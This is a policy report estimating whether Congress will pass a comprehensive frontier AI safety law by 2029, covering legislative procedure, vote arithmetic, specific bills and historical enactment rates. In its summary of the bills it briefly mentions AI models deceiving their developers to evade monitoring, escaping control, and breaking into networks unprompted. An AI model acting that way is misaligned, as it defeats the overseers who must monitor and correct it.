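# Can Congress pass a comprehensive frontier AI safety law? Estimating the odds and comparing the routes

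## How a federal AI law would be made, and who controls Congress

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks across many subjects, and a small number of companies train them. Members of Congress have introduced many bills on the safety of these models, but as of early December 2026 Congress has not enacted a broad law on the subject. This is limited evidence that one won't pass, because Congress enacts only a small share of the bills on any subject. The odds of a frontier AI safety law depend on how a bill becomes law, where bills usually stop, and who will hold the votes when the new Congress takes its seats in January 2027.

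Bills define a frontier AI developer as a company above a numerical threshold, usually for the computing power used to train a model, the company's revenue, or both.

In this report, a comprehensive statute is one law that sets binding safety duties for frontier developers, names a regulator and gives it enforcement powers. A narrow provision does less. It might order a federal agency to study AI-enabled cyberattacks, or give a permanent legal footing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. A provision that binds companies, such as one protecting employees who report dangers, is still narrow if it has no regulator behind it. Congress could pass several narrow provisions in a year without coming close to a comprehensive statute, so a single forecast for "AI legislation" is of little use in estimating the odds of either.

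### From introduction to signature

Congress has two chambers, a House of Representatives with 435 voting members and a Senate with 100, and both must pass a bill with identical text before it goes to the President. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's own research staff, describes the usual order of steps and notes that many bills do not follow it.

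A member introduces the bill, and the Speaker, who leads the House, refers it to every committee with jurisdiction over some part of it. The Senate nearly always refers a bill to one committee, the one responsible for its main subject. An AI bill that touched commerce, national security and the courts would probably go to several House committees, each working on its own portion. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and the chair decides which ones get attention, so many bills get no further. If the chair takes a bill up, the committee may hold hearings with outside witnesses and then a markup, a meeting where members vote on changes and decide, by majority, whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Chairs rarely schedule a markup if they expect to lose the vote.

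The majority party's leaders control the House floor schedule. They send most bills through a fast procedure called suspension of the rules, which allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but needs the support of two-thirds of the members voting. They send contested bills through the Rules Committee, where the majority outnumbers the minority nine to four. The committee writes each bill's terms of debate, and the House can then pass the bill by simple majority, which is 218 votes if all 435 members vote.

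Passing a bill is harder in the Senate, where no rule lets a simple majority end debate on a bill, so opponents can stop it from ever reaching a final vote. This is called a filibuster, and today a senator can do it by signaling an objection, without standing and talking. Supporters can overcome a filibuster through a cloture motion. At least 16 senators must sign the motion, and the Senate votes on it two days of session later. Cloture takes three-fifths of the Senate, normally 60 votes, and supporters often have to win it more than once because the motion to take up a bill is itself open to debate. Final passage then needs only a simple majority, but a bill with 59 supporters still fails if the other 41 senators are determined to block it.

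The Senate can skip all of this by unanimous consent. If nobody objects when a leader asks to bring up a bill, the chamber takes it up at once, and many uncontroversial bills pass that way. A single senator can prevent this, usually by telling the leader privately beforehand that they will object, which is called placing a hold.

When the two chambers pass different versions, they send amendments back and forth or appoint a conference committee to negotiate a compromise. Both chambers must then approve the result, and a Senate minority can filibuster that too.

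The President has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the finished bill. Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Overrides are rare, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that Congress typically has to accommodate the President's position earlier in the process.

Supporters of an AI safety measure have four routes through these steps:

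- A stand-alone bill travels under its own number and has to clear every stage by itself.
- The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year, regularly carries provisions on other subjects.
- Appropriations, the annual bills that fund the government, can carry other provisions too, because a failure to pass them shuts down federal agencies.
- Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by simple majority, under strict limits on what the bill may contain.

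Congressional staff use "vehicle" for a bill that leaders expect to pass and "rider" for a provision attached to it that mainly concerns something else. Riders are easier to propose in the Senate, where senators may in most circumstances offer amendments unrelated to the bill. House rules normally forbid such amendments, though the Rules Committee can propose a waiver. Of the four routes, only reconciliation avoids the Senate's 60-vote threshold, and under all four the bill must still go to the President.

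### The Congress that convenes in January 2027

Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. They had 260 House seats by 4 December, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). No party has won more since the Democrats took 267 in 1990. Republicans have 173, and the last two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs. The Democrats' choice for Speaker is Hakeem Jeffries of New York.

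The Associated Press called the last Senate race, Alaska's, on 17 November. *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the result brought the Democrats to 56 seats, counting two independents who sit with the party. Republicans hold the other 44.

The table sets these totals against each threshold. It assumes that every member votes and that every Democrat votes yes.

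| Step | Votes required | Democratic seats | Republicans needed | Share of all Republicans in the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House passage, simple majority | 218 | 260 | 0 | – |
| House passage under suspension of the rules | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| Senate final passage, including reconciliation | 51 | 56 | 0 | – |
| Overriding a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 | 17% |
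| Overriding a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

If Democrats win both Louisiana runoffs, an override would need 28 House Republicans instead of 30. The Senate is the tighter constraint either way, because an override needs a quarter of Republican senators, compared with about one in six House Republicans.

These are minimums, because every Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans required. A majority that includes members from Kansas, Texas and Mississippi is unlikely to agree on everything. Gregory Wawro, a Columbia University political scientist who has written a history of the filibuster, told Greene (2026) that the larger majority does not mean its members will vote in lockstep. In the House, Jeffries could lose 42 Democrats on a bill and still pass it without a single Republican, whereas in the narrow majorities of recent years a handful of members could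 hold up a bill. Michele Swers of Georgetown University told Lee that small groups within a party "wield a lot of influence" when margins are that thin.

Control also brings the power to set the agenda. Members of the majority party chair every committee, so from January Democrats decide which AI bills get a hearing and a markup in both chambers. This affects the early stages, where many bills stop, much more than the later ones.

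President Trump will be in office for all of the 120th Congress, which runs from 3 January 2027 to 3 January 2029. His term ends on 20 January 2029. On election night, PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) noted his promise to veto the Democrats' agenda. An AI safety bill may or may not count as part of that agenda, and this greatly affects how many Republican votes it needs. With the President's support, a bill needs four Republican senators and could probably find more. To override his veto, it needs eleven, plus about thirty House Republicans, willing to vote against a President of their own party.

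### Could Democrats lower the 60-vote threshold?

A simple majority of senators can change the filibuster without a new law by setting a new precedent, known as the nuclear option. Both parties have used it to end the 60-vote requirement for nominations, but the requirement still applies to ordinary bills. Since Vice President Vance would break a tie for the Republicans, Democrats would need 51 votes of their own, so a caucus of 56 could lose five. Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026), a commentary by the reform group Expand Democracy, counted at least four who have publicly opposed abolition: Senators Fetterman, Rosen, Warner and King. If those four and two others voted against abolition, it would fail.

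The Democrats' leadership contest is further evidence of this. On 1 December Chuck Schumer held on as Senate Democratic leader against Chris Van Hollen, who had called the filibuster anti-democratic and wanted to abolish it. Schumer has refused to commit either way since the election, according to *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026). In January 2022 he tried to weaken the filibuster for voting rights bills only, but lost when two Democrats sided with the Republicans. Trump spent much of 2026 pressing Republicans to scrap the rule, but their Senate leader, John Thune, repeatedly said he lacked the votes.

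Smaller changes have a better chance than abolishing the filibuster. Some Democrats favour exceptions for particular kinds of legislation, or a return to the talking filibuster, in which opponents have to hold the floor. Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, have proposed a bipartisan package. As Mesa described it, the package would keep the 60-vote threshold in general but let bipartisan bills pass by simple majority, and it would cut the floor time after a successful cloture vote from 30 hours to 12. An AI safety bill with a few Republican sponsors might benefit. But the package needs 67 votes, and its sponsors want to hold the vote before Daines retires in January.

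Even abolishing the filibuster would change less than it seems to. Independent Voter News argued that the veto limits any reform until 2029, since the President could still block a bill that no longer needed 60 votes. That is right for a bill he opposes, but less clearly so for one he is indifferent to or mildly favours, where four Republican senators might be the only obstacle left. The rest of this estimate assumes that the 60-vote rule remains through January 2029.

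### The lame duck

The new majorities do not take office until 3 January 2027. Until then the 119th Congress keeps its powers, with Republicans controlling both chambers and holding 53 Senate seats. If it meets between the November election and that date, the meeting is called a lame duck session, even though most of its members will be back in January.

Congress has held a lame-duck session after every election since 2000, thirteen in a row, compared with only twelve in the previous six decades, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024 (74th-118th Congresses)* (2026). In those thirteen sessions it enacted 49 regular appropriations acts and 26 stopgap funding measures, along with major authorisation bills that included the annual defence bill. Deadlines explain much of this, since funding tends to run out in December and a bill can become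 law only during the two-year Congress in which it was introduced. Any AI bill still pending on 3 January 2027 will therefore lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and start over in committee.

The President can also pocket-veto a bill at the end of a Congress. He has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill. If Congress adjourns for good before the ten days run out, he can kill the bill by not signing it, and no override is possible because the Congress that passed it no longer exists. A bill that reached him after about 22 December 2026 would be at risk of a pocket veto because the ten days would run past the end of the term. Leaders can reduce this risk by keeping Congress formally in session into January, as they did in eight of the past nine Congresses, but they cannot extend the term.

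On 30 November, Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026), quoting Politico, reported that less than three scheduled weeks remained in the lame duck, with government funding due to expire on 11 December. Marketplace's *Congress returns to Washington after the "blue wave." What's on the docket?* (2026) had already described a stopgap bill as the way to avoid a shutdown. The defence bill is also unfinished. Politico also listed the farm bill, nominations, and legislation on permitting, college athletics and stock trading by members of Congress. AI was not on the list, although it was in the headline of ABC News' *Military funding, AI and more* (2026) when Congress returned in September. The list was not exhaustive, but a comprehensive AI statute with any prospect of passing within three weeks would very likely have been on it. An AI provision could still become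 law this session as a rider on the defence or funding bill.

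## Define the bill whose odds are being estimated

The odds of a comprehensive statute are meaningless unless it is clear which laws would count as one. The definition must be precise enough that people who disagree about AI policy would still agree afterwards on whether Congress had passed such a law.

### A test for "comprehensive"

A law counts as a comprehensive statute here if it meets four conditions. The first three turn the working definition into a checklist, and the fourth adds a deadline:

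1. It places binding safety duties on frontier developers, so voluntary testing does not count.
2. It names a regulator, meaning an agency or official who supervises those duties.
3. It gives the government power to enforce them through fines, lawsuits or orders to stop.
4. It becomes law by 3 January 2029, when the 120th Congress ends. A bill that clears both chambers in the last days also counts if the President signs it within his ten days.

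The estimate covers any successor to the bills described below, whatever its title or number, because those bills will very probably lapse with the present Congress. A successor could pass on its own or as part of the defence bill.

The test also ignores how strict the duties are, when they start, and whether the law overrides state rules. A weak law with a regulator and modest fines would count. That is a drawback for readers who care only about a strong law, but it is easier to agree on whether a law contains a fine than on whether it is strong.

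Many advocates set the bar higher. On 16 September 2026, a coalition including the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to the Senate's party leaders (ARI, 2026). They said they would expect, at minimum, safety standards that the government sets and companies must meet, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that leaves states free to go further. A law could pass the four-part test without meeting any of these demands, so the odds of a law that satisfies the coalition must be lower than the odds estimated here.

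### The bills, from disclosure to licensing

Proposals for a federal check on powerful models are older than the current bills. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act with one other Republican and three members of the Democratic caucus. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review the most powerful models before release. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later, and Romney retired.

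Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, followed in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Their bill would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers of the largest models from releasing them unless they take part.

The House began to produce detailed text in June 2026, when Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft covered workforce development, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards as well as frontier models. On 23 July, the two members introduced the frontier portion as a separate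 bill (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*), the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). Trahan released a revised version in November, without Obernolte formally on it.

Senators were meanwhile negotiating their own bill. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Four days later, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters account of what is probably the same bill.

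Two more bills appeared this week, according to Targeted News Service. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats from California and Virginia, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released draft text of the SAFE (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations) AI Act on 2 December. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate the next day.

The table orders these texts by how much say the government would have over whether a company may release a model. The last column shows whether each text meets the first three conditions of the test.

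| Bill | Sponsors by party | What developers must do | What the government can do | Comprehensive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft, June 2026) | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats (House) | Publish a safety framework and undergo an independent audit every six months | Fine up to $1 million per violation per day | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats (House) | Publish reports, report incidents within 72 hours, undergo annual audits; the largest also hire an outside verifier | Suspend a model for up to 90 days at a time when catastrophe is imminent; fine up to $10 million per violation per day | Yes |
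| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision, November 2026) | Democratic only (House) | Undergo independent verification, with no binding federal safety standards | Block dangerous models | Yes |
| Senate draft (Reuters account, September 2026) | Probably both parties | Meet a legal duty of care | Block unsafe models | Probably |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | 1 Republican, 1 Democrat (Senate) | Submit models for government testing before release | Bar release by developers that do not take part; fine at least $1 million a day | Yes |
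| SAFE AI Act (draft, December 2026) | 1 Republican, 2 Democrats (House) | Meet government-set standards, admit government evaluators, report incidents | Block release, issue emergency halts, limit how fast capabilities grow | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Democratic only (Senate) | Obtain approval before release | Refuse approval | Yes |

Two entries are marked "probably". The Great American AI Act has binding duties and fines, but it is less clear whether it creates a regulator. It would put CAISI into law with $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026), but CAISI has so far tested models without enforcing rules. LawAI, a legal research institute, nevertheless classed the draft as a comprehensive frontier AI safety bill. That seems right, since mandatory audits backed by daily fines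 amount to supervision. If Congress enacted only the CAISI clause, the result would fail the test. The Senate draft is also marked "probably" because some official would have to exercise its power to block models, and a finished bill would almost certainly name one.

One proposal is stronger than any in the table. In September lawmakers unveiled Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would pass the test if enacted, but a ban is a different kind of law from the others.

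One draft from industry falls near the weak end. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the July FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. If that argument is right, a law like this could satisfy all four conditions and still leave the government with less power than it has now, so a high probability of a comprehensive statute doesn't imply a high probability of a safer outcome.

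### Who has duties, and what they are

The FRONTIER Act of July is the best worked example, because its legal text is complete and several later proposals borrow its structure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from computing power. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A company that has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on money over the preceding 36 months:

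- A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

The Great American AI Act had used a simpler threshold for large developers, $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

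One weakness of the FRONTIER definition is that the official in charge may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. The official must take better algorithms into account, yet these let a company build an equally capable model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The money tiers don't help, because they apply only to companies that have already crossed the computing threshold. A very rich company that reached the frontier with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would have no obligations under the bill.

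Each tier adds duties to those of the tier before it. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model, covering the model's intended uses and the results of any catastrophic risk assessment. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

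A large developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it decides whether a model is dangerous, how it protects the model from theft, and how it chooses whether to release the model or use it internally. The government sets the framework's minimum contents. An outside auditor checks each year only whether the company followed its own framework.

The very largest developers face a more demanding check and must hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the government, to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. Safeguards meet the bill's standard if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The IVO reports at least every six months. Companies choose and pay their own IVOs, which could bias the judgments. To limit this, the bill includes conflict-of-interest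 rules, and an IVO would lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be unsafe, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer ignored it. Congress's audit office would also report every year on how independent the IVOs are, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. These measures might be enough, but financial auditing has similar rules and still has scandals.

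Incident reports have the shortest deadlines. A developer has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department once it reasonably believes a critical safety incident has happened. The category covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), loss of control, and catastrophic harm. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must contact law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the department a summary of the risks from models they use only internally, normally every three months.

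The SAFE AI Act would replace much of this private checking with government checking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the latest texts and rates it the strongest. The act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any use, including by the company's own staff, and would require models to meet standards that the government writes. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act keep the independent verifiers.

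SAFE would also let CAISI limit how quickly a developer's models gain capabilities, limit the inputs to building them, and require specified levels of human oversight. None of the earlier bills attempted this. Hashim and colleagues concluded that CAISI could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. This power would be much larger than anything in the July bill, and companies would probably fight this provision hardest.

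### Power to stop a model

Under the July FRONTIER Act, a model is legal until the government acts against it. The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and needs only a preliminary finding. A final order lasts 90 days and needs a written finding, and each renewal needs a new one. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then challenge it in federal court in Washington. An IVO that sees an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

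The same section would be the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so a future administration could not use another law to impose a broader ban on those grounds. Supporters can present this limit as legal certainty.

Under MONITOR's licensing system, a company may not release an advanced model until it has approval, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays the release. Under emergency orders, the model stays on the market until someone in government makes a finding, so slowness favours the company. This explains most of the difference between the FRONTIER and MONITOR rows of the table.

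The Hawley-Blumenthal bill falls between these positions. It requires developers to take part in government testing before release, but not to pass the tests. SAFE goes further by letting the Commerce Secretary block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous and by adding emergency powers. Jacobs described the emergency powers as powers to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

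The Senate draft combines a blocking power with a duty of care, which in American law is a general obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Regulators and courts decide what was reasonable in a given case. That makes the duty less predictable for companies than a list of required documents, but also slower to go out of date.

### Penalties, liability and start dates

Most violations of the July FRONTIER Act carry a fine of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation. Failing to register costs $10,000 a day. Defying an emergency order costs up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully is a crime. The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in can sue.

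A single violation that ran for a year at the maximum fine of $1 million a day would cost a company $365 million. That is roughly a fifth of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top tier, which brings in about $1.7 billion. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, it is under 1%, and the emergency order is the more serious threat.

In addition to civil penalties, SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, a developer could be liable if its model broke into another company's network during a test, even though nobody had told the model to do it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* noted that the act contained protections for whistleblowers.

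Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after enactment, although its emergency powers would begin almost at once. Hashim and colleagues called the delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so fast. The July FRONTIER Act requires frameworks and audits after one year, but its main check on the largest developers, the IVO requirement, begins up to a year after the government first licenses an IVO. The licensing rules have a 180-day deadline. If the government and the companies used all the time allowed, outside verification would start about 18 months after enactment at the earliest, no sooner than most of SAFE.

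The timing affects the President's calculations. If SAFE became law after 20 July 2027, most of its duties would begin after Trump leaves office on 20 January 2029, and his successor's administration would be the first to enforce them.

### Who has signed on

Three Republicans (Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) and three Democrats (Trahan, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam) backed both the June draft and the July bill, the two House texts that would override some state AI laws. The revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE and MONITOR would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues reported that Trahan was still talking to Obernolte about the revised FRONTIER Act.

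So far, the House bills with the most Republican support give the government less power and leave the states less room to regulate. The sample is too small to establish a pattern, and SAFE and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill are exceptions, since both are strong bills with a Republican sponsor. Hawley is the only Republican senator among the named sponsors of these seven texts. From January, a bill backed by him and all 56 Democratic senators would still be three short of the 60 votes needed to end debate.

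## Start from the record of past bills

The simplest starting point is to count how often Congress enacts similar bills. The rates below range from 3% to 75%, depending on which bills count as similar, and that choice affects the estimate more than any of the arithmetic.

### Every bill introduced

In a typical two-year Congress, members introduce about 10,000 bills and about 300 of them (3%) become law, according to LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, in which three political scientists summarise their own research. Nay's *Predicting and understanding law-making with word vectors and an ensemble model* (2017) reports that Congress enacted 2,513 of almost 70,000 bills from 2001 to 2015, or 3.6%.

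These rates leave out hitchhiker bills, which become law inside another bill. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, went looking for them with software that works much like plagiarism detection, matching the text of bills that apparently died against the text of laws. About half of all the bills that became law had done so as hitchhikers. If 300 bills pass under their own numbers, roughly 300 more pass inside them, and the rate doubles to 6%. The Center for Effective Lawmaking found a similar split in 2024, with more than 200 bills passing alone and another 200 inside larger packages, according to the University of Virginia's *Is Congress Getting Anything Done?*

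Even 6% understates the chance that a bill's ideas become law. Casas and his co-authors counted only whole bills that Congress absorbed into other bills within the same two years. They left out bills that survived in part, and ideas that came back later under another sponsor. They give the example of Senator Abraham Ribicoff's bill to strengthen federal regulation of car safety, which stalled in committee despite 12 cosponsors. Early the next year the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced a bill with much of the same language, and it became the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Act of 1966. Ribicoff's effort is a failure if counted by bill number, but the estimate for frontier AI would count it as a success because it includes successor bills.

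The date of the count also matters. *2023 congressional recap* (Howerter, 2024) reports that members had introduced 10,762 measures and enacted 34, or 0.3%, by 1 January 2024, halfway through the 118th Congress. The Indiana Lawyer's *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session* put the total at 78 later in 2024, when 35 days in Washington were left on the calendar. The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 240 laws for the second session, which brought the final total to 274. So about 70% of that Congress's laws came in its last few months, and a bill that looks stuck in the summer of 2028 could still pass that December.

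### Bills that leaders take up

Most of the 10,000 bills are a poor comparison for a serious AI bill. Some name post offices and are easy to pass. Many others exist mainly to show where the sponsor stands, and nobody who controls the schedule is trying to pass them.

Curry and Lee (2026), in *Congress as Problem Solver*, measured how often Congress enacts laws on the priorities of the leaders who control its schedule. They drew these priorities from the opening speeches of every House Speaker and Senate majority leader from 1985 to 2024, and from the bills that leaders had given the low numbers reserved for priorities (H.R. 1 to 10 and S. 1 to 5). They found 312 priorities over 20 Congresses. Congress enacted a law on 152 of them, or 49%, about sixteen times the rate for all bills.

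Leaders' backing doesn't account for all of that gap, because leaders tend to pick issues on which they think a law is possible. The definition of success is also loose. In 54% of the successes, the majority opened with a strong partisan proposal and then dropped contentious parts to win minority votes. The majority got its way over the minority's opposition in only 14% of the successes, or about 21 of the 312 priorities (7%). An AI bill that leaders adopt therefore has a fair chance of becoming some kind of law, but a much smaller chance of becoming the law they first proposed.

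Cosponsors are a weaker signal. *How coalition size shapes bill cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Pereira, Preti and colleagues, 2026) analyses cosponsorship from 1973 to 2025 and cites earlier research finding that the number of cosponsors matters mainly for whether a committee considers a bill. It also finds that very small groups of sponsors are the most bipartisan, and stayed that way as Congress polarised, while groups of a few dozen are the most partisan. The even split on the House AI bills sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats is therefore fairly ordinary, and an even split among sixty sponsors would be more impressive.

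### Prominent issues and landmark laws

Sarah Binder, a political scientist at George Washington University and the Brookings Institution, uses a different method to remove the bills that nobody is pushing. In *Polarized We Govern?* (2014), she listed every legislative issue discussed in the unsigned editorials of the *New York Times* and kept those that drew at least four editorials in a single Congress. She then used news coverage and congressional documents to check whether Congress and the President had acted on each issue. Her gridlock score is the share of these prominent issues on which they had not.

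The score was 34% in 2001–02 and 71% in 2011–12, which roughly tied with 1999–2000 for the postwar high. When one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, the score averaged 40%, though it reached 60% in 2003–04 under Republican control. *Legislating in Polarized Times* (Binder 2018) extends the series to 2016, but the scores given here stop in 2012, so they are old evidence about a Congress that begins in 2027. They agree fairly well with Curry and Lee's finding that majority parties failed on 51% of their priorities.

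AI would very probably pass the four-editorial test in 2027–28. That doesn't mean a comprehensive statute has a 30% to 65% chance, because Binder's standard for success is lower than the four-part test. She counted a two-year highway bill as a success in 2012, although such bills traditionally lasted about six years. By the same standard, a law that only made CAISI permanent might count as a success on AI.

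Part of the 2001–02 result came from a crisis. Eight of that Congress's 35 prominent issues arose directly from the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress acted on all eight. Among the other 27, the failure rate was about 44%. Binder cites the 2008 bank rescue as another case of Congress moving fast when it had to. A serious AI disaster could raise the odds of a law in the same way, which an average over ordinary years would not reflect.

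David Mayhew, a Yale political scientist, counted only bills that became law. His 1991 book *Divided We Govern* lists the landmark laws of each Congress from 1946 to 1990, using first the judgements of people writing at the time and then the later judgements of policy specialists. He found 12.8 such laws per Congress when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency, and 11.7 when control was divided, a gap of about 9% that was not statistically significant.

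This matters because control will be divided from January. Other researchers have since found a larger effect. One team sorted all 17,663 public laws of 1945–94 by importance and concluded that divided control reduced the number of landmark laws by about 30%, with no real effect on the next tier of laws. Ansolabehere and Palmer estimate that Congress passed about four fewer significant acts per two-year term under divided control in the twentieth century. Binder's updated figures fall in between. Divided control was associated with more gridlock, but the effect just missed statistical significance unless she left out 2003–04. She found stronger effects from polarised parties and from disagreement between the House and Senate. That disagreement should be milder in 2027–28, when Democrats run both chambers.

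Lowering the odds by up to a third for divided government seems reasonable on this evidence, but that is too little to settle whether a law can pass. Divided government has more effect on how a law passes. Curry and Lee list seven party-line victories since 2009, all under single-party control of Congress and the presidency. The average landmark law of the past fifty years won 77 votes in the Senate. Matching that with all 56 Democrats in favour would take 21 Republicans.

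### AI bills so far

Congress has so far enacted none of the broad AI bills, which include Romney's in the 118th Congress (2023–24) and at least three formally introduced in the 119th.

Counts of AI bills in general are less useful because trackers disagree about what qualifies. Outside trackers found well over a hundred in 2023–24, many of which called for an agency study or mentioned AI in passing. By any count, the share that passed as standalone bills is close to zero.

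The clearest AI-related success is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule. The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent and the House passed it 409–2. Congress can therefore pass an AI-related law with binding duties, a regulator and penalties, at least when the harm is familiar and almost nobody will defend it. The act is weak evidence that Congress could pass a frontier safety law, because frontier developers would have much more to lose from one and much more money to fight it.

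### Major regulatory laws

A better comparison is with bills that, like the frontier AI bills, would have placed new duties on a powerful industry and had a federal agency enforce them. The table lists three that passed and three that did not.

| Measure | Who controlled Washington | Votes | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank financial reform (2010) | Democrats | House 237–192, Senate 60–39 | 13 months from the administration's plan | Law |
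| Chemical safety reform (2016) | Divided | House 403–12, Senate voice vote | 11 years from the first bill, 3 from the first bipartisan one | Law |
| GENIUS Act on stablecoins (2025) | Republicans | Senate 68–30, House 308–122 | About 3 years from the first stablecoin bills, 5 months from its own first version | Law |
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act (2022) | Democrats | House committee 53–2 | Introduced in June, lapsed at the end of that Congress | No floor vote |
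| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | Divided | None in full committee | Draft in April, committee cancelled its June markup | No floor vote |
| Kids Online Safety Act (2024) | Divided | Senate 91–3 | More than 2 years from the first bill to the Senate vote | No House floor vote |

Chemical reform is the closest match. Under a 1976 law, the Environmental Protection Agency had great difficulty restricting dangerous chemicals, and states had begun to write their own rules. Manufacturers wanted one national standard, while environmental groups wanted a stronger agency. Under the compromise, the agency must make a safety finding before a new chemical goes on sale, and its decisions override some state rules. Congress could strike the same bargain on frontier AI. But the first chemical bill was introduced in 2005 and reform didn't pass until 2016, while the estimate here covers only one two-year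 Congress.

The recent financial crisis and a large majority helped Democrats pass Dodd-Frank, but they still needed three Republican senators, and the motion to end debate got exactly 60 votes. Curry and Lee note that, of the seven party-line laws they identify, it is the only one that passed without a fast-track procedure that avoids the filibuster.

The GENIUS Act regulates stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The President wanted it, and the industry wanted the respectability of federal rules. The bill still failed its first Senate vote, 48–49, on 8 May 2025, when Democrats who had supported the idea held out for changes. Eleven days later a revised version got 66 votes, and 18 Democrats voted for final passage.

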